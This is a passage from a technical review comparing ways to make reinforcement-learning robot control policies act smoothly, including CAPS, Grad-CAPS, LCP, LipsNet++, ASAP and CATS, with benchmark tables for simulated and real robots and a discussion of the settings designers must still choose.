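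This term is the second difference from the reward terms described earlier, moved into the policy's loss. It is also divided by the net movement over the two steps, so that zigzags count for more. For example, a rise of 15 followed by a fall of 10 has a second difference of 25 and a net movement of 5, which gives 5. A rise of 15 followed by a rise of 10 has a second difference of 5 and a net movement of 25, which gives 0.2.

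Their final formula weakens this scaling. To avoid dividing by numbers near zero, it multiplies by tanh(1/movement) instead of dividing by the movement. Tanh levels off at 1, and the factor already exceeds 0.96 for any movement below about 0.5. Where actions run from −1 to 1, most steps are probably that small, so the penalty is nearly the plain second difference.

On the simulated HalfCheetah, SAC's return was 13,060 without smoothing, 10,126 with CAPS and 13,092 with Grad-CAPS. However, CAPS reduced the average change in action by 39% and Grad-CAPS by only 10%, so Grad-CAPS may have kept its return partly by smoothing less. The Humanoid results are better evidence for Grad-CAPS. It reduced the changes nearly as much as CAPS did (34% against 39%) and had a higher return (8,014 against 7,076). Lee and colleagues kept the CAPS weight at 1 in these tests, although their wave-tracking experiment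 had shown that CAPS is sensitive to this weight.

### LCP and LipsNet++: penalising steepness

Lipschitz-constrained policies, or LCP, come from Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*. They noticed that humanoid policies trained with smoothness rewards had smaller slopes than policies trained without them, and decided to penalise the slopes directly. Their penalty is

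λ_gp · average of ‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖²

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy, which samples its actions during training, picks action a in state s, and ∇_s is the gradient with respect to the input s. The penalty is large when a small change in the observation greatly changes which actions are likely.

For a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation σ_a for every action, the average equals the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, divided by σ_a². Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the policy less steep. If σ_a is also trainable, training can instead lower the penalty by increasing σ_a, which makes the actions more random but does not make the deployed controller smoother.

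The LCP penalty also has to cover all of the policy's inputs. The humanoid policy's input included a history of past observations. When Chen and colleagues applied the penalty only to the current observation, action jitter more than doubled, from 3.21 to 7.16, because the policy could still react sharply to changes in the history.

Song and colleagues identify two causes of fluctuating actions, sensor noise and steepness in the controller. LipsNet++ addresses the first by changing the network and the second by changing the loss. A filter layer in front of the controller learns which frequencies in the observations matter and suppresses the rest, while a penalty on the controller layer's Jacobian reduces steepness. Because the filter is part of the network during training, the rest of the policy can adapt to it, which it can't do with a filter added afterwards.

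### ASAP: learning which states are similar

CAPS generates similar states by adding noise, some of which the machine may be unable to reach. ASAP, a 2026 method by Kwak and Hwang, treats states as similar if the machine could have reached them from the same previous state. Kwak and Hwang prove that the distance between such states is bounded if random disturbances are bounded and the physics responds to them smoothly.

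The network gains a second output that predicts the next action from the previous state. Training pulls this prediction and the action the policy chooses towards each other. Since the prediction approximates an average over all the states that could have followed, the policy learns not to react to small differences among them. In a simulator without random disturbances, those differences have to come from randomness in the policy's own actions.

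ASAP adds a second-difference term from Grad-CAPS to a similar-state term, and the second-difference term accounts for most of the reduction in oscillation. With PPO on Hopper, the oscillation score fell from 1.709 to 0.241 with the second-difference term alone and to 0.179 with both terms. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, it fell from 1.764 to 0.541 and then to 0.345. Including the similar-state term also lowered the average return on Hopper from 2,963 to 2,691, a loss well within the spread between runs.

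### CATS: one term and a rising weight

If the temporal term does most of the work, a designer might not need a spatial term at all. Ahn and colleagues tested this idea in 2026 with CATS, short for "Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness". It adds one penalty to the policy's loss:

(k/K) · λ · L_T

where k is the number of steps taken so far and K the total planned. The weight rises in a straight line from zero to λ, so the policy first learns the task and then learns to do it smoothly. In CATS, L_T is the average squared difference between the actions at successive states.

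The usual objection is that a temporal term only smooths the policy along the paths it has taken, and leaves it free to react steeply to noise in other directions. Ahn and colleagues answer with a bound,

L_S ≤ 2·L_T

This L_S, which differs from the one in CAPS, is the average squared difference between the policy's actions at two states, u and v. These are drawn independently from the states that could have led to a next state s′, which is itself drawn at random from those the machine visits.

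The proof starts with a given s′, for which the average squared distance from the actions at its predecessors to the action at s′ equals the variance of the predecessors' actions plus the squared distance from their mean to the action at s′. That variance is half the average squared difference between the actions at two independently drawn predecessors. Averaging over s′ gives L_T = L_S/2 plus a nonnegative term.

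For example, suppose two equally likely states lead to the same s′, and the policy's actions are 0.2 and 0.6 at those states and 0.5 at s′. Then L_T = (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05. If we draw two of the earlier states independently, their actions differ by 0.4 half the time and are otherwise equal, so L_S = 0.16/2 = 0.08, which is below 2 × 0.05 = 0.10.

The bound covers only states that share a next state, while sensor noise produces states that merely look close to the true one, so the bound alone does not show that the policy resists noise. Ahn and colleagues assume that nearby states often lead to overlapping sets of next states, and they tested whether the policies resisted noise in practice. In most settings, CATS policies reacted to noise about as little as policies trained with explicit spatial penalties, with the exception of the lunar lander with SAC. Adding noise to the next state in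 the penalty made policies less sensitive on the lander and the pendulum, but it also lowered their returns.

The table compares policies without smoothing and with CATS, averaged over ten training runs.

| Task | PPO oscillation | PPO return | SAC oscillation | SAC return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.464 → 0.127 | 1,411 → 2,973 | 2.286 → 0.557 | 3,656 → 4,251 |
| Hopper | 1.162 → 0.222 | 2,658 → 3,002 | 1.507 → 0.259 | 2,656 → 3,046 |
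| Walker | 1.682 → 0.407 | 3,510 → 4,071 | 1.268 → 0.419 | 4,189 → 4,714 |
| Lunar lander | 0.209 → 0.194 | 221 → 227 | 0.424 → 0.196 | 276 → 278 |
| Pendulum | 0.469 → 0.343 | −218 → −184 | 0.984 → 0.291 | −149 → −149 |

CATS reduced the oscillation score by 63.2% on average, with reductions ranging from 7% on the lander with PPO to 91% on Ant with PPO. The average return did not fall in any of the ten cases. CATS also added the least training time of the methods tested, 19.8%, compared with 83.5% for the slowest.

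The comparison with other smoothing methods is less fair, because Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and LipsNet++ for these tests, choosing the smoothest setting that kept the return acceptable, but used settings from the ASAP study for CAPS, Grad-CAPS and ASAP. A fairer test varied the strength of each CAPS term on its own. The two terms gave similar returns at moderate smoothness, but the temporal term kept much more of the return under strong smoothing.

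In one case, the method with a spatial term was still smoother under heavy noise. On Walker with PPO, without noise, CATS was smoother than CAPS (0.407 against 0.505), but at the highest noise level CAPS was smoother (0.961 against 1.116), with almost the same return.

### CATS on a robot arm

Ahn and colleagues also trained PPO, CAPS and CATS policies for a Franka Research 3 arm in simulation and ran them on the real arm. The policies used camera images, the target's coordinates and the arm's own joint readings. In one task the arm had to hold its tip near a target for a second, and in the other it had to put a cube down within 5 centimetres of a target. They did not randomize the simulator's physics during training, a step that normally helps policies transfer to hardware. For each method, they picked the policy that was most successful in simulation.

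| Result on the real arm | PPO | CAPS | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held within 5 cm | 1 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Held within 10 cm | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Cube placed | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Oscillation, reaching | 6.104 | 0.081 | 0.105 |
| Oscillation, placing | 0.977 | 0.094 | 0.088 |

Smoothing clearly helped the arm stay near its target. The plain PPO policy had met the 5-centimetre standard in 88.5% of simulated attempts, but on the real arm it swung too much to stay close. The evidence for a difference between CATS and CAPS is weaker, since it rests on one policy for each. Even the CATS policy stayed within 5 centimetres in only a sixth of its attempts on the real arm, compared with 100% in simulation. Smooth commands did not correct the other differences between the simulator and the real arm.

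### Direct comparisons with reward penalties

Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches by training simulated humanoids with LCP, smoothness rewards, a low-pass filter or no smoothing. Each result is an average of three training runs.

| Method | Action jitter | Energy | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.19 | 42.68 | 28.87 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.86 | 32.83 | 24.98 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.74 | 25.92 | 26.56 |
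| LCP | 3.21 | 24.57 | 26.03 |

Policies trained with LCP had 44% less jitter than those trained with smoothness rewards, while the differences in energy and return were within the spread between runs. Both methods removed most of the jitter, so using either one matters much more than which one is used. Chen and colleagues report five strengths of the LCP penalty but only one set of smoothness rewards, so a better-tuned reward might close the gap. They then used LCP policies to make four real humanoids walk, but did not run the smoothness-reward policies on hardware.

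The DeCap study found the opposite on another humanoid, where a reward with two action penalties gave smoother leg motion and a higher task return than LCP.

*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* compares more settings. Its direct method penalises the sum of the squared slopes in the Jacobian, always with a weight of 10. A simulated character had to copy three motions, and for each one the table gives the percentage of the command signal's energy above 10 hertz. The paper describes these frequencies as unnatural for a human.

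| Method | Walking | Backflip | Table-tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
| Action-rate penalty, weight 0.01 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| Action-rate penalty, weight 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Action-rate penalty, weight 1 | 1.5 | failed | 0.5 |
| LCP | 9.5 | 33.5 | 21.0 |
| Jacobian penalty | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Jacobian penalty, linear network | 0.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

The reward penalty, like the Jacobian penalty, worked for all three motions with a single weight, 0.1. On the backflip and the footwork, it also left less high-frequency energy than the Jacobian penalty did in an ordinary network. The study nevertheless argues for the Jacobian penalty because one weight works for every motion, whereas the reward penalty needs tuning. A reward weight of 1 did prevent the character from learning the backflip.

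That penalty also made each round of training take about 1.5 times as long and almost doubled the number of rounds needed. The linear network avoids most of this slowdown. It takes only the motion to be copied as input and outputs a table of gains, which the controller multiplies by the character's state. This table is the Jacobian, so penalising it takes almost no extra computation. The design only suits tasks with a recorded motion to follow.

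Penalizing a policy's steepness, or how sharply its commands vary with the state, does not guarantee that the commands change slowly over time. In the backflip, the character's state changes so fast that even a policy that isn't steep has to change its commands quickly. An action-rate penalty applies to these changes directly.

LCP's poor scores in the table may come from how its penalty was weighted. As printed, the study's version of LCP multiplies the slopes by the exploration noise, which has a variance of 0.01, and uses the same weight of 10 as the Jacobian penalty. The resulting penalty is on average a hundredth of the Jacobian penalty. The original LCP formula divides by the noise variance instead, which would make it a hundred times stronger than the Jacobian penalty, so this comparison is weak evidence against LCP.

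Most other benchmarks cannot settle the question because they have no reward-penalty baseline. The Grad-CAPS, ASAP and CATS studies compare smoothing methods only with one another and with unsmoothed policies. The CATS study also cites the reports of oscillation under sparse rewards as a drawback of reward penalties, but it does not test a penalty. Christmann and colleagues excluded reward penalties because they wanted methods that leave the reward unchanged.

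Christmann and colleagues' results show, however, that direct smoothing can fail in the same way as a heavy reward penalty. They recommend combining LipsNet with L2C2, a relative of CAPS, because the combination improved smoothness by 26.8% and reduced return by at most 2.8%. These figures exclude two of the eight tasks because their results varied widely. On one of them, the lunar lander, the combination's return fell from 170 to −281. The researchers suspect that the policy got stuck optimising for smoothness before it had learned to land.

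### What the designer still has to know

None of these methods needs a formula for smoothness in the reward, but each has settings that depend on the machine or the task.

| Method | States or actions it compares | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| CAPS | successive states; a state and a noisy copy | two weights, noise scale |
| Grad-CAPS | three successive actions | one weight |
| LCP | a state and its immediate surroundings | one weight |
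| ASAP | states reached from the same previous state; three successive actions | three weights |
| CATS | successive states | final weight |

Mysore and colleagues set the noise scale σ from the sensor noise they expect or the error they can tolerate, so the designer has to know the sensors. The effects of σ and the weight λ_S also overlap. Suppose a policy multiplies an error by a gain g, the reward is minus the square of the remaining error, and the original errors have a mean square of 1. The best gain under the spatial term is then about 1 − 0.4·λ_S·σ, so doubling σ has the same effect as doubling λ_S. The effects differ for a policy with sudden jumps, because a larger σ also smooths jumps further from the current state.

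Choosing the penalty strength takes the same judgement as choosing a reward weight. For CAPS, Christmann and colleagues used weights one tenth as large on the robot tasks as on the standard benchmarks. With LCP, raising λ_gp from 0.002 to 0.01 cut the humanoid's return from 26.0 to 16.1 and its average joint speed by about three quarters, leaving it sluggish. Yet 0.002 worked on all four real humanoids. The software rescales every observation by its typical variation before the policy receives it, which probably helped the same weight work on different robots.

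The temporal term also depends on the control rate. Doubling the rate roughly halves the difference between successive actions in a steady movement, so the designer has to adjust the term's weight when the rate changes, as with an action-rate penalty. With CATS, the designer also has to choose the training length in advance, because the schedule reaches full strength only at the planned end.

The hardest thing to know may be which states should have similar actions. A foot a millimetre above the floor and a foot resting on it differ very little in joint angles, but may need very different torques. If one of these states has a noisy copy on the other side of contact, CAPS can penalise the policy for responding correctly. ASAP and CATS take their comparisons from recorded movement, so the designer doesn't have to define a neighbourhood, but they still push the actions just before and just after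 a footstep to be similar.

### Hover thrust, slip and collisions

All these penalties limit how much the action changes, and none limits how large it is. A policy that holds every motor at full power has L_T = L_S = 0. Yu and Lee ran into this in 2023, when quadrotors trained with the CAPS terms sometimes used excessive thrust to correct errors quickly. They added a third term to the loss,

L_M = ‖π(s_t) − ā‖

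where ā is a nominal action. For a policy that sets all four motors, ā is a quarter of the drone's weight per motor, the thrust needed to hover. Their simulated drone has a mass of 2.15 kilograms, so this is about 5.3 newtons each. For their pair of policies, it is a total thrust equal to the weight and no turning torque.

The designer therefore needs to know the aircraft's mass, much as RE+AL's designers needed to know the motor level at which their drone hovers. Like a penalty on action size, the term also keeps pulling the policy back to hover thrust when the drone needs more thrust to hold its position in a downdraught. Yu and Lee report no results without L_M and no real flights, so we don't know how much it helps.

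Foot slip, contact forces and collisions can't be handled with a direct penalty like L_T, for a different reason. The software can differentiate L_T because it depends only on recorded states and the network's outputs. Slip also depends on how the foot and floor interact after the policy has acted, and an ordinary simulator returns the amount of slip without its gradient with respect to the network's weights. The designer has to penalise such quantities in the reward or set limits on them, and Mysore and colleagues accept that some behaviour may always need reward terms. The two approaches are easy to combine. Shen and colleagues, for example, trained their stair-climbing humanoid with a direct penalty on steep responses and reward penalties for collisions and energy use.
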